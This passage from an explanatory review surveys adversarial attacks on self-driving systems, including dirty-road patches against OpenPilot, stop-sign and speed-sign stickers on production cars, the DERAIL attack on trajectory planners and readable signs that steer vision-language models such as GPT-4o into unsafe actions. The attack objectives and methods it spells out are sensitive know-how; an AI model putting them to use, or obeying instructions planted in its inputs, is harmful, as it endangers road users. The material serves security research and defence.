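where v is the speed, δ the error at the front wheels in radians, t the time and L the wheelbase, the distance between the axles.

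In a car with a steering ratio of 15, a steady error of 2 degrees at the steering wheel turns the front wheels 2/15 of a degree, or 0.0023 radians, off course. With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the car shifts sideways by 0.27 metres in the first second and by a total of 1.1 metres after two if nothing corrects the error. If the error lasts for only one frame of 0.05 seconds, the shift is 0.7 millimetres. The car then points 0.06 degrees the wrong way, which carries it another 2.7 centimetres sideways over the next second.

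Zhou and colleagues describe the angles in their driving data as steering-wheel angles. With the ratio and wheelbase above, their 19.8 degrees would shift the car by about 4 centimetres in a third of a second, not a metre. Even if the figure were for the front wheels, the shift would be less than 0.6 metres. Their board could still be dangerous, but only if it misled the network for much longer.

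Over such a period, the car's movement changes what the network sees. Suppose the network turns the steering wheel back by 4 degrees for each metre the car is off centre, and also reacts to the car's heading so that it doesn't swing from side to side. If an attack adds a constant 2 degrees of steering, the car moves half a metre off centre, where the correction cancels the added steering, so in a wide lane the car never reaches the line.

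Feedback can also make matters worse. A poster takes up more of the camera's view as the car approaches, so its effect on the steering may exceed the correction. The drift may bring the car into positions that were rare in the network's training data. And if the attack changes the software's estimate of where the lane is, every correction steers the car towards the wrong place.

Kong and colleagues came closest to testing this with a poster, using a person in place of the car's automated steering. The person drove at 5 mph and, for one second per frame, turned the wheel according to the error calculated for the network. The car ended up 1.5 metres off its path with the altered poster, reaching the kerb after 10 seconds, or about 22 metres, compared with a deviation of 0.47 metres with the original poster. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of newer driving models, subtracts the deviation of an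 undisturbed run before it counts an attack as successful. Subtracting the 0.47 metres in the same way leaves about a metre due to the altered poster.

### The dirty road patch

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) altered the road surface, which a lane-keeping camera has to capture. They targeted automated lane centring, a driver-assistance function that keeps the car in the middle of its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source product that owners can add to many ordinary cars by mounting a dashcam.

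In OpenPilot, a neural network finds the lane lines, the software plots a desired path from them, and a controller calculates the steering angle. The software limits changes in that angle to 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. A new camera frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, so fooling one frame can turn the steering by at most 1.25 degrees. At 45 mph (72 km/h), that shifts the car by about 0.3 millimetres before the next frame.

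An attacker therefore has to fool the system on many frames in a row, and each success moves the car, which changes the next frame. Sato and colleagues account for this by simulating the drive as they design the patch. They start from one recording of the road without a patch. For each frame, they convert the picture into a view from above, insert the patch, and run OpenPilot's software on the result. They use a simple model of the car's motion to calculate its new position from the steering command, then shift and rotate the next recorded frame to match. Finally, they combine the gradients from all the frames, adjust the patch, and repeat the process.

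The controller's calculations generally have no usable gradient, so the objective acts on the desired path one step earlier. In simplified form, the search minimises

± Σₜ Σ_d ρ′ₜ(d) + λ · (size of the perturbation),

where ρₜ(d) is the sideways position of the desired path at distance d ahead in frame t, and ρ′ₜ(d) is its slope. The sign decides whether the path bends left or right. A larger λ makes the pattern fainter. The search also allows only shades of grey darker than the lane markings, and it leaves those markings visible, so the result resembles a dirty road repair.

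Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds, a driver's average reaction time according to a California handbook for commercial drivers. To reach the line, the car had to shift 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. They ran four kinds of test, each of which reproduced different parts of the real situation.

| Test | Real elements | Result |
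|---|---|---|
| 80 cases from recorded drives | Road images and OpenPilot's software | Success in 97.5–100% of cases, after 0.9 seconds on average |
| Printed road at 1:12 scale | Printed patch and OpenPilot's camera | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, against 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | OpenPilot's software, steering the simulated car | A crash into a barrier or truck in every run, after 0.97 or 1.36 seconds on average |
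| Toyota Camry at 28 mph | The car and its own safety features | A collision with cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs |

Such short times are physically plausible. A car going 65 mph, with the ratio and wheelbase of the earlier example, would reach the highway lane line in about 0.8 seconds if the wheel turned as fast as OpenPilot's limit allows.

Simulating the drive made Sato and colleagues' attack more successful than the usual averaging method, which optimises a patch for random positions and angles around a single frame. With 36-metre patches, the averaging method succeeded in 50% of cases and theirs in 100%. With 12-metre patches, the figures were 0% and 66%.

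A driver who finds the patch suspicious could take over before it has any effect. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people pictures from the driver's seat. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over just before the attack began to work. With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% said they would take over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about as many as for a plain repair patch. People in a moving car may behave differently from how they answered the survey.

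The Camry test is the least direct of the four because it used no patch on the road. Instead, the researchers replaced the output of OpenPilot's lane detector with a sequence recorded in the simulator, so the car's camera played no part in the false lane. The test does show how the safety features responded. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Lane departure warning failed because it relied on the same lane detector. Automatic braking never activated, but this is weaker evidence because the cardboard boxes may be a poor stand-in for the vehicles it is designed to recognise.

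Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never drove a real car over a real patch. They had no private test track, and OpenPilot would not engage in their car below 28 mph. They tested only one product, so it was still unknown whether the attack works on other makers' systems. Patches made for one version of OpenPilot's lane detector fooled two other versions 63% of the time on average. They tested the scale model in light of up to 1,210 lux, typical of an overcast midday, while direct sunlight is around 100 times as bright.

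According to UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research*, the researchers informed 13 companies that develop lane-centring systems, and 10 replied that they had begun investigating. The university's account doesn't name those companies or give their findings. Later tests on purchased cars provide some of this missing information.

### Stop signs that fool the detector but not the car

Attacks on stop signs at first gave the opposite result. Wang and colleagues reproduced or obtained altered signs from three published attacks and filmed them from the roadway, from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often four object detectors missed the signs at each distance. They then simulated a car whose software also included tracking, planning and control, and made it miss its stop sign at the same rates.

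Five combinations of attack and detector hid the stop sign in 5% to 71% of frames. At 25 to 35 mph, none of them made the car cross the stop line in cases where it stopped properly for an unaltered sign. A tracker keeps an object after the detector loses it and drops it only after several misses in a row. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. With one attack, the detector still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker kept it and the car stopped.

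The highest success rate, 71%, is also misleading. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in five of them, all beyond 20 metres, that detector missed even a clean sign. By the same calculation, a clean sign would score 66%. The attack therefore added only about 5 percentage points, most of them at very short range, too late to affect braking.

The simulation drops detections at random, independently in each frame, whereas a real pattern may fool the detector many times in a row from similar views. Since the tracker stops tracking a sign only after consecutive misses, independent misses could make the car look safer than it is. The results also depend on the tracker's settings. With gentler braking at 35 mph, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs under one setting and 50% under another.

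Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how a car approaches a sign. A sign's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed records far more frames with a small sign than with a large one, and the number of frames at a given size s is proportional to 1/s². The new attacks weighted sizes by 1/s² instead of equally, as earlier attacks had. They also concentrated on the distances between where the detector first picks up the sign and where it becomes too late to brake.

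With both changes, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on speed and detector. The share of frames in which the detector missed the sign rose much less, for example from 41% to 62% for one detector. A fairly modest increase in missed frames can therefore make a previously ineffective attack dangerous, if the additional misses occur at the right distances.

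At least one earlier attack, a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors, did cause collisions before the redesign, in about 47% of simulated runs. The redesign raised that to about 82%.

### Measuring the whole drive

Sato's and Wang's results differ mainly because Sato and colleagues designed their attack for a moving car, while the original stop-sign attacks targeted individual frames. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) compares the two studies and argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

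Much of the newer work still uses simulators, but it measures driving directly. *AD²* (2026) records the car's distance from the lane centre 20 times per simulated second and varies how often the attack occurs. This can show whether the car recovers between disturbances. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) runs OpenPilot in a closed loop on simulated roads with misleading visual conditions, and evaluates both its lane detection and its final driving decisions.

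*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested a closed-loop attack on a physical vehicle that used a newer driving model and had instructions to go straight. In one of two settings, a patch designed to steer the vehicle left turned the steering by 20.5 degrees on average, and one designed to steer it right turned it by 13.1 degrees, compared with 1.4 degrees in normal driving. A third patch brought the steering back to nearly straight, so the attacker could control the vehicle's direction as well as disturb it.

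## Are newer driving models harder to fool?

Many recent research models output a trajectory instead of the single steering angle that earlier models produced. A trajectory is a list of positions and headings for the car over the next few seconds, which separate control software turns into steering, throttle and brake commands. Vision-language models take in text along with the camera images, describe the scene in words, and then name a manoeuvre or output a trajectory.

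The attacker's goal depends on what the model outputs. A steering network outputs one number, which the attacker tries to raise or lower. A planner outputs a path, and a small change to it may be harmless, so the attacker needs a path that leads off the road or into another vehicle. With a vision-language model, the attacker can aim for a particular answer, such as "accelerate", and can put readable text in the scene as well as altering pixels.

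### How a planner picks a path

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners with a method they call DERAIL. Each planner scores candidate trajectories and outputs the highest-scoring one. One is DiffusionDrive, which starts from a small set of typical paths and refines them in two steps. The other three are versions of GTRS, which score fixed lists of 4,096 to 16,384 trajectories.

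A neural network turns images from three cameras into a map of features seen from above. One or more small networks, called scoring heads, use this map to score each candidate path. The planner outputs the path with the highest score, and no separate program checks it for collisions. Two of the GTRS versions have extra heads that predict collisions and departures from the road, but these heads use the same feature map, so an altered image can make their predictions wrong too.

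Suppose a safe path scores 5.0 and a path into the car ahead scores 4.8. An attacker who shifts the difference by just over 0.2 switches the whole plan to the second path, whereas a steering network's output would move only a little. The candidates always include dangerous paths, because the list is the same in every scene and a swerve that is safe on one road may hit a wall on another.

Like the choice of a label, the choice of the highest score has no useful gradient. To design the perturbation, Bouzidi and colleagues replace it with an average of all the candidates, using softmax to turn their scores into weights,

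τ̂ = Σ wᵥ τᵥ, where wᵥ = exp(βℓᵥ) / Σ exp(βℓᵤ).

Here τᵥ is a candidate path, ℓᵥ is its score, and β is a constant that sets how heavily the average weights high scores. With β = 1, the two paths in the example get weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In tests of the attack, the planner chooses a path as it normally does.

The attacker maximises a weighted sum of three terms. With xₜ and yₜ as the forward and sideways positions of the averaged path at step t, and Δₜ as the distance between successive points, they are:

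- forward aggression: mean of xₜ − γ · Σ|yₜ|
- boundary push: mean of |yₜ| + μ · max|yₜ|
- sudden braking: −mean of Δₜ + λ · Σ(Δₜ − Δₜ₋₁)²

The first term rewards driving far and straight ahead regardless of obstacles, the second rewards drifting sideways, and the third rewards slow, jerky progress. None of them needs the correct path as an input, whereas the 2019 attack on steering angles needed the human driver's angle. The terms partly counteract each other. Removing the braking term raised collision rates for three of the four planners, but removing the forward term cut the rate for GTRS-Dense from 48.7% to 17.7%.

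### What DERAIL did to the planners

The attack is white-box. In the digital version, Bouzidi and colleagues altered only the front camera's image, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In what they call the physical version, they pasted a patch onto another vehicle in the recorded images but never printed one.

They used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. It simulates a car following the planner's chosen path and scores the result from 0 to 1, with a 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. The planner never sees images from the car's new position, so this is not a full closed-loop test.

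Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the score falls at all. By that measure, the digital attack succeeded 100% of the time against every planner, but even a patch of random colours "succeeded" in 42% to 55% of cases. Collision rates are more informative:

| Planner | Digital test: no attack | Digital test: DERAIL | Patch test: no patch | Patch test: random patch | Patch test: DERAIL |
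|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The digital attack cut the average driving score by 40% to 80%, and the patch cut it by 3% to 13%. Even the patch figures may overstate the attack's strength, because the researchers trained a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on the same drive.

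The attack's objective made a large difference. An earlier method that maximises the planner's own training error produced collision rates of only 8% to 31% under the same limit on pixel changes. Its gradient was almost unrelated to the direction that causes collisions (cosine similarity near zero), while DERAIL's had an average similarity of 0.35 on one drive and 0.50 on another.

Computing a digital perturbation takes one or two seconds, which is too slow to attack a moving car. However, a single perturbation prepared in advance for all frames cut scores by 28% to 76%. Blurring the images, adding noise or changing their colours before they reached the planner gave DiffusionDrive some protection but barely helped the GTRS planners.

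An attacker without the planner's weights would do much worse. Perturbations had almost no effect when Bouzidi and colleagues moved them between DiffusionDrive and GTRS, which process images at different resolutions and with different networks. Perturbations moved between GTRS versions, which share much of their image processing, lowered scores by about 10% at most.

Bouzidi and colleagues also argue mathematically that repeated refinement amplifies the attack. If d is the error in the path before a step, the error afterwards is at most A · d + B, where A is the amplification and B is the new error that the altered features add. With A = 1.5, B = 1 and no initial error, the limit is 2.5 after two steps and 113 after ten. But this is an upper limit, and DiffusionDrive takes only two steps, so the measured collisions are much stronger evidence that these planners are vulnerable.

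### A whole route in traffic

*AD²* tested attacks on two models, Transfuser and Interfuser, as they drove a 1,130-metre route through a simulated town with heavy traffic. Both models combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the attacks affected only the cameras.

The attacker had no access to the models, not even to query them. One attack blurred the images to imitate acoustic interference, and another added coloured strips to imitate electromagnetic interference. The third added faint patterns designed to make object detectors report things that aren't there.

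The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. Blurring had the clearest effect:

| Blurred frames | Transfuser: score | Transfuser: infractions | Interfuser: score | Interfuser: infractions |
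|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | none | 74.2 | none |
| Every 11th | 36 | 2 collisions | 70 | 1 red light |
| Every 4th | 18 | 3 collisions | 26.1 | 1 collision, 1 red light |
| Every frame | 0.1 | 11 collisions, 3 red lights | 1.5 | 2 collisions, 1 red light |

At 20 frames a second, blurring every 11th frame means about two blurred frames a second. The researchers conclude that even such sparse attacks can destabilise driving, but their other results are erratic. Severe interference on every fourth frame left Transfuser with a perfect score, while the same interference on every 11th frame cut it to 21.6. Several attacked runs of Interfuser scored higher than its unattacked run, which timed out because the car drove too cautiously. The researchers appear to have run each setting only once, and a single collision with a vehicle takes 40 points off a perfect score. The evidence is therefore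 strong for continuous blur but weak for attacks on occasional frames.

The researchers also built a detector that checks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between successive frames. It labels each set of images as normal or as one of the three attacks. After training on one route, it correctly classified all 4,450 test samples from another, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

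This perfect result covers only the attacks used in training, and the researchers assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Methods that looked for anything unusual, without being trained on the attacks, caught the blur but had trouble with the other two. Measuring the false alarm rate also requires a larger test. The detector raised no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be about 0.17%, or two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second. The researchers suggest that a detected attack could trigger a safe stop, but leave building that response to future work.

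### Billboards and readable signs

A vision-language model gives the attacker a sentence to aim for. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed patterns on a bus shelter and a billboard in a simulator. They chose a target sentence, such as one telling the driver to accelerate because the road is clear, and minimised

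L = 1 − cos(e, e*),

where e and e* are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the model's answer and of the target sentence. The attack is black-box and estimates the gradient from about 6,000 queries per pattern.

The three models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, recommended the attacker's action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the pattern, they recommended an inappropriate action in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. The wrong answers lasted an average of six to eight consecutive sampled frames, or three to four seconds, so software that ignores brief errors would probably not remove them. Fernandez and colleagues call the experiment closed-loop, but this success rate counts recommendations, not crashes. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures driving more directly, by route completion and infractions, in closed-loop attacks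 on SimLingo, another language-based model.

An attacker can also place written instructions in the scene. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with signs showing short commands. For the driving test they used DriveLM, a procedure in which a model answers a series of questions about six camera images and then one about what the car should do. They ran it on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B, without training either for driving.

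The attack looks for the sign π, meaning its wording and colours, that maximises the number of images i for which

f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = tᵢ.

Here g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, p is the question, f is the model's answer and tᵢ is the action the attacker wants. A language model generates phrases and learns from failed attempts, and a random search then finds the best combination of phrase and colours. When the goal was to make GPT-4o drive on, the full search succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 66% for signs in plain colours and 58% for a phrase picked at random from the list.

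Across all target actions, the signs succeeded 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o. On images that the search had not used, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 81.9% of the time with a sign and 2.1% without one. InternVL gave it 51.3% of the time with a sign and 33.1% without one, an increase of only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better text recognition, which would mean that a more capable model was easier to fool.

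They also printed signs for a small robot vehicle whose path was blocked by another robot. The model was supposed to answer "stop", and the attacker wanted "proceed". GPT-4o gave the wrong answer in 87.8% of cases with a sign on the other robot, 92.5% with a sign beside the path, and 4.3% with no sign. The rates for InternVL were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%, respectively. These rates measure the models' answers to photos taken by the robot's camera, not collisions. The only closed-loop test used a simulated drone, which landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with a sign and in none without.

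GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) tested instructions hidden in images on GPT-4o and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, though not for driving. Success depended on whether the model could read the text and whether it refused to comply. General progress could therefore raise the risk by improving reading or lower it by improving refusals.

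### Does reasoning protect the car?

Some evidence suggests that reasoning in words makes pixel attacks harder. Burbano and colleagues also tried an ordinary adversarial patch on LLaVA-V1.6, an open model that reasoned step by step about where a drone should land. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. They attribute this resistance partly to the step-by-step reasoning. But they designed the patch to change only the final answer, so a patch aimed at the reasoning might do better.

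Reasoning did not protect the robot from misleading signs. In one case, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because the sign suggested it was safe. A driving model has to check whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. It shouldn't be told to ignore all text, because cars have to obey temporary signs and people directing traffic.

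*ReasonBreak* tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, NVIDIA models that write out their reasoning and plan a trajectory. The attack left the images unchanged and corrupted the models' text input with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters. In closed-loop simulation, this pushed the car significantly off its path in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. Changes in the written reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path, so software that monitors the reasoning could miss a dangerous manoeuvre. However, the models largely ignored harmful instructions when the text was clean, and a simple spelling-correction program greatly reduced the attack's success.

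### Comparing the tests

The success rates can't rank these models, because the attackers had different access and the researchers counted different things.

| Study | Attacker's access | Test | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzidi and colleagues | White-box | Recorded images, then a simulated path | Driving score and collisions |
| *AD²* | Black-box, no queries | Closed-loop simulation with traffic | Route completed and infractions |
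| Fernandez and colleagues | Black-box, with queries | Simulated approach to a sign or crossing | Recommended action in each frame |
| Burbano and colleagues, driving tasks | Black-box, with queries | Recorded images and photos from a robot | Recommended action in each image |
| *ReasonBreak* | Black-box, altered text | Closed-loop simulation | Extra distance from the correct path |

None of these studies attacked a car on sale. GPT-4o was a commercial product, but the researchers built the driving system around it themselves.

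### Backup sensors and independent checks

A second sensor helps only if the software relies on it when the camera fails. Transfuser's lidar kept working throughout the *AD²* tests, yet the car still crashed repeatedly when its cameras were blurred. Interfuser, which also has a safety controller that limits risky commands, coped better with the subtler attacks. Across the 15 settings with false objects or interference, it averaged a score of 62, against 38 for Transfuser, although it scored lower than Transfuser without an attack. The two models differ in other ways, so the controller may not explain the whole gap.

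Extra scoring heads protected some DERAIL planners more than others. GTRS-Dense, which has several heads, had about half the collision rate of the single-head GTRS-DP, but GTRS-Aug, which also has several, did only slightly better than GTRS-DP. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest checking the chosen path with fixed geometric rules before the car follows it, though they did not test this. The check would need reliable positions for nearby objects, and if it took them from the same altered camera image, it could approve the dangerous path.

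Running two different planners side by side might also help, since perturbations barely transferred between DiffusionDrive and GTRS. But each of those perturbations targeted only one planner. Bouzidi and colleagues expect perturbations optimised against several planners at once to transfer better, and an attacker who knew that a car used two planners would have reason to use this method.

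## Do the attacks work on cars on sale?

Few researchers have tested cars as sold to customers. An early attempt came in March 2019 from Tencent Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese internet company Tencent that looks for security flaws in vehicles. Its report, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, covers tests on a Tesla Model S 75 with software version 2018.6.1. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, keeps the car in its lane while the driver supervises.

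The team had already broken into the Autopilot computer, so they could feed altered images to its neural network and read the output while they designed their attacks. Most outsiders wouldn't have this access, but someone using the finished attacks would not need to break into the car.

The team first tried to make a lane line disappear. In stored images, heavy noise over the left line removed it from the network's output, but fainter noise changed almost nothing. On a real road, patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest change that worked was conspicuous enough that they expected a driver to notice. They concluded that lane recognition was robust against attempts to hide a line, and guessed that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

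A network that readily fills in broken lane lines may also detect lines that don't exist. When the team added three tiny squares to a camera image, this network reported a lane with high confidence. The team then stuck a few small markers on the ground at an intersection and let the car steer itself across. The car treated the markers as a continuation of its right-hand line, then mistook the real left-hand line on the far side for its right-hand one and entered the lane for oncoming traffic. The white paper doesn't say how many times the team ran this test, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

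The same break-in also let the team steer the car with a wireless gamepad, in some conditions at high speed. The kind of intruder that Chernikova and colleagues assumed might therefore be able to turn the wheel directly.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies with a summary of the work. Tesla had fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad attack in updates in 2017 and 2018. It dismissed the stickers as "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. That defence depends on the driver reacting before the car crosses the line. Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, nevertheless commended the researchers.

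No one appears to have publicly retested the stickers on later Tesla software. In course slides, Ju (2024) describes a later academic study in which researchers, some from the same lab, attributed the weakness to lane detection that is too sensitive to subtle markings. The attack is therefore evidence about one software version from 2018, and little evidence about a Tesla sold today.

### A strip of tape on a speed sign

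In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers at the security company McAfee designed stickers that made a surrogate model, their own sign classifier connected to a webcam, misread a 35 mph sign. They then showed the altered sign to a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, which both read signs with a Mobileye camera built around the EyeQ3 chip. The stickers worked on the camera almost at once, and it read the sign as 85 mph.

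The researchers then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working. They reduced the four stickers to a single piece of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3, and the camera still read 85. The webcam classifier had needed all four stickers in particular places, so in this case the product was easier to fool than the research model. The final attack also depended little on optimisation, since the tape makes a 3 look more like an 8.

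Some of these cars could pass the misread limit on to the cruise control. In the first version of that feature, double-tapping the lever set the car's speed to the limit it had read, and the test car began to accelerate towards 85. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* says that both models sped up by 50 miles per hour, but according to McAfee's own account, the testers braked well before the car reached 85.

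Mobileye told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign could fool a person too, and that it had not designed the camera for autonomous driving, which would also use maps and other data. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. When McAfee retested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, the tape did not fool it, though McAfee calls this testing "very limited". Tesla's newest models at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read speed signs. So the flaw seems to have disappeared from new cars but remained in old ones, whose owners could not upgrade the hardware.

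### Hiding signs from four cars

Each of these demonstrations involved one company's equipment, and researchers rarely publish failed ones. To find out how often published attacks work on production cars, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four models from leading US brands for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Wang had also led the 2023 simulations in which altered stop signs fooled the detector but not the car.

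The four cars tested were among these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the makers, the paper labels the cars C1 to C4 without matching the labels to models. C1 recognised stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised speed limits, and C2 recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

Wang and colleagues chose three sign-hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP₂ (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They used each attack to design a sticker pattern on each of two surrogate models, the object detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. With five functions to test, this gave 30 combinations, and they made three drives for each. Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time.

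| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Runs in which a production car missed the sign |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The six successful runs came from 2 of the 30 combinations, each of which worked three times out of three. Both hid the stop sign from C2. That car recognised every altered speed limit sign, and the other three cars recognised every sign. FTE had by far the best record on research models and had fooled one unidentified production car in its original paper, but it never worked in these tests.

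Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain these failures. None of the three had published code, so the researchers made their own versions and consulted the original authors. On the surrogate models, their versions of RP₂ and FTE worked about as well as the originals had, and their version of SIB did better, at 84.5% against 60.5%. Map data can't explain the failures either, because the signs stood temporarily on the roof of a car park, where no map would list them.

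### How far the result reaches

All the tests took place on that one roof, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. The cars therefore had about six times as long to recognise each sign as they would have on an ordinary street. This should make hiding a sign harder, so the attacks might have succeeded more often in a faster test.

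The researchers ran each combination only three times, so an attack that failed might still work occasionally. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard didn't display the sign when the driver needed it. No test measured whether a car braked or changed speed.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. The figure counts all the sales of five brands, although for four of them they tested only one model. Different models from one brand, or different years of the same model, may use different cameras and software, as McAfee's two Mobileye results suggest. The percentage therefore reflects the brands' sales more than the security of their cars. The test is still much broader than earlier ones, which covered one model at most.

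### Cars that remember a sign

Something outside the neural network may partly explain the low success rate. Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, and hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood.

C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after a minute, but C1 lost it every time. These three cars stored the sign's type and location until they had passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking, which the 2023 simulations included, typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most. Storing the sign until then makes sense because a speed limit applies from the sign onwards. The cars that read speed limits displayed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign.

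Such a car remembers a sign once it has recognised it. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign therefore has to fool the car at every moment when it could recognise the sign, but one who wants it to accept a fake sign needs to succeed only once.

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to recognise a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, probability of hiding it all ten times. A fake sign that the car accepts only 10% of the time at each chance has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, probability of being accepted at least once. By the usual measure, the average over all frames, the first attack looks nine times as good as the second.

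Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into two measures of success:

hiding = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n) and faking = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n), with m = d / (v · t).

Here researchers divide the approach to the sign into n bands of distance, and fᵢ is the attack's success rate in band i. The number of chances, m, depends on the distance d at which the system can first detect the sign, the car's speed v, and the shortest time t the system needs to memorise a sign. With a detection distance of 30 metres, a speed of 30 mph and a memorising time of half a second, m is about 4.5. The exponent m/n adjusts for the difference between the number of chances and the number of bands.

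They consider two to five chances realistic at normal speeds. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

Most of the apparent success disappeared when the researchers applied the hiding measure to printed signs filmed outdoors, using research detectors instead of the cars. In the table, "transferred" means the average over six detectors that the attacker had not used to design the pattern.

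| Attack | White-box: average over frames | White-box: with memory | Transferred: average over frames | Transferred: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack can fail because it is weak over one range of distances. In the white-box test, FTE hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 metres, but in only 3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car that remembers the signs it detects would almost certainly have stored this one before it came close.

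The formulas treat the chances as independent, but real ones are not. A pattern that fools a detector at 20 metres will probably also fool it at 19. If the outcomes always agreed, the 90% attack in the example would succeed 90% of the time and the 10% fake only 10% of the time, as the old measure implies. Real outcomes are partly correlated, so the formulas probably overstate how hard hiding is and how easy faking is.

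Memory doesn't fully explain the results on the four cars either. C1, which lacks it, recognised all six altered stop signs, while C2, which has it, missed two. Something else protected C1, perhaps a better detector or one that differs more from the surrogates. The makers don't publish their software, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell why C2's stop-sign function was so vulnerable.

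### Fake signs

If the reasoning about memory is right, fake signs should be a more serious threat to production cars than hidden real ones. In the same recalculation, SIB's method for creating fake stop signs succeeded 64.2% of the time on unfamiliar detectors, about five times as often as its method for hiding real ones.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested fake traffic signs on real cars. They used a text-to-image generator to produce patterns that resemble logos or street art. During generation, they adjusted the picture to raise a sign detector's confidence that it was seeing, for example, a stop sign. They also steered the picture away from features that people rely on, such as the word "STOP". Without the adjustment for detector confidence, the patterns fooled detectors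 less than 1% of the time.

Researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past the printed patterns on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each scenario, with the pattern either straight ahead or off to one side. The patterns were meant to make one car detect a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The researchers made sure each car had cleared its memory between runs. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

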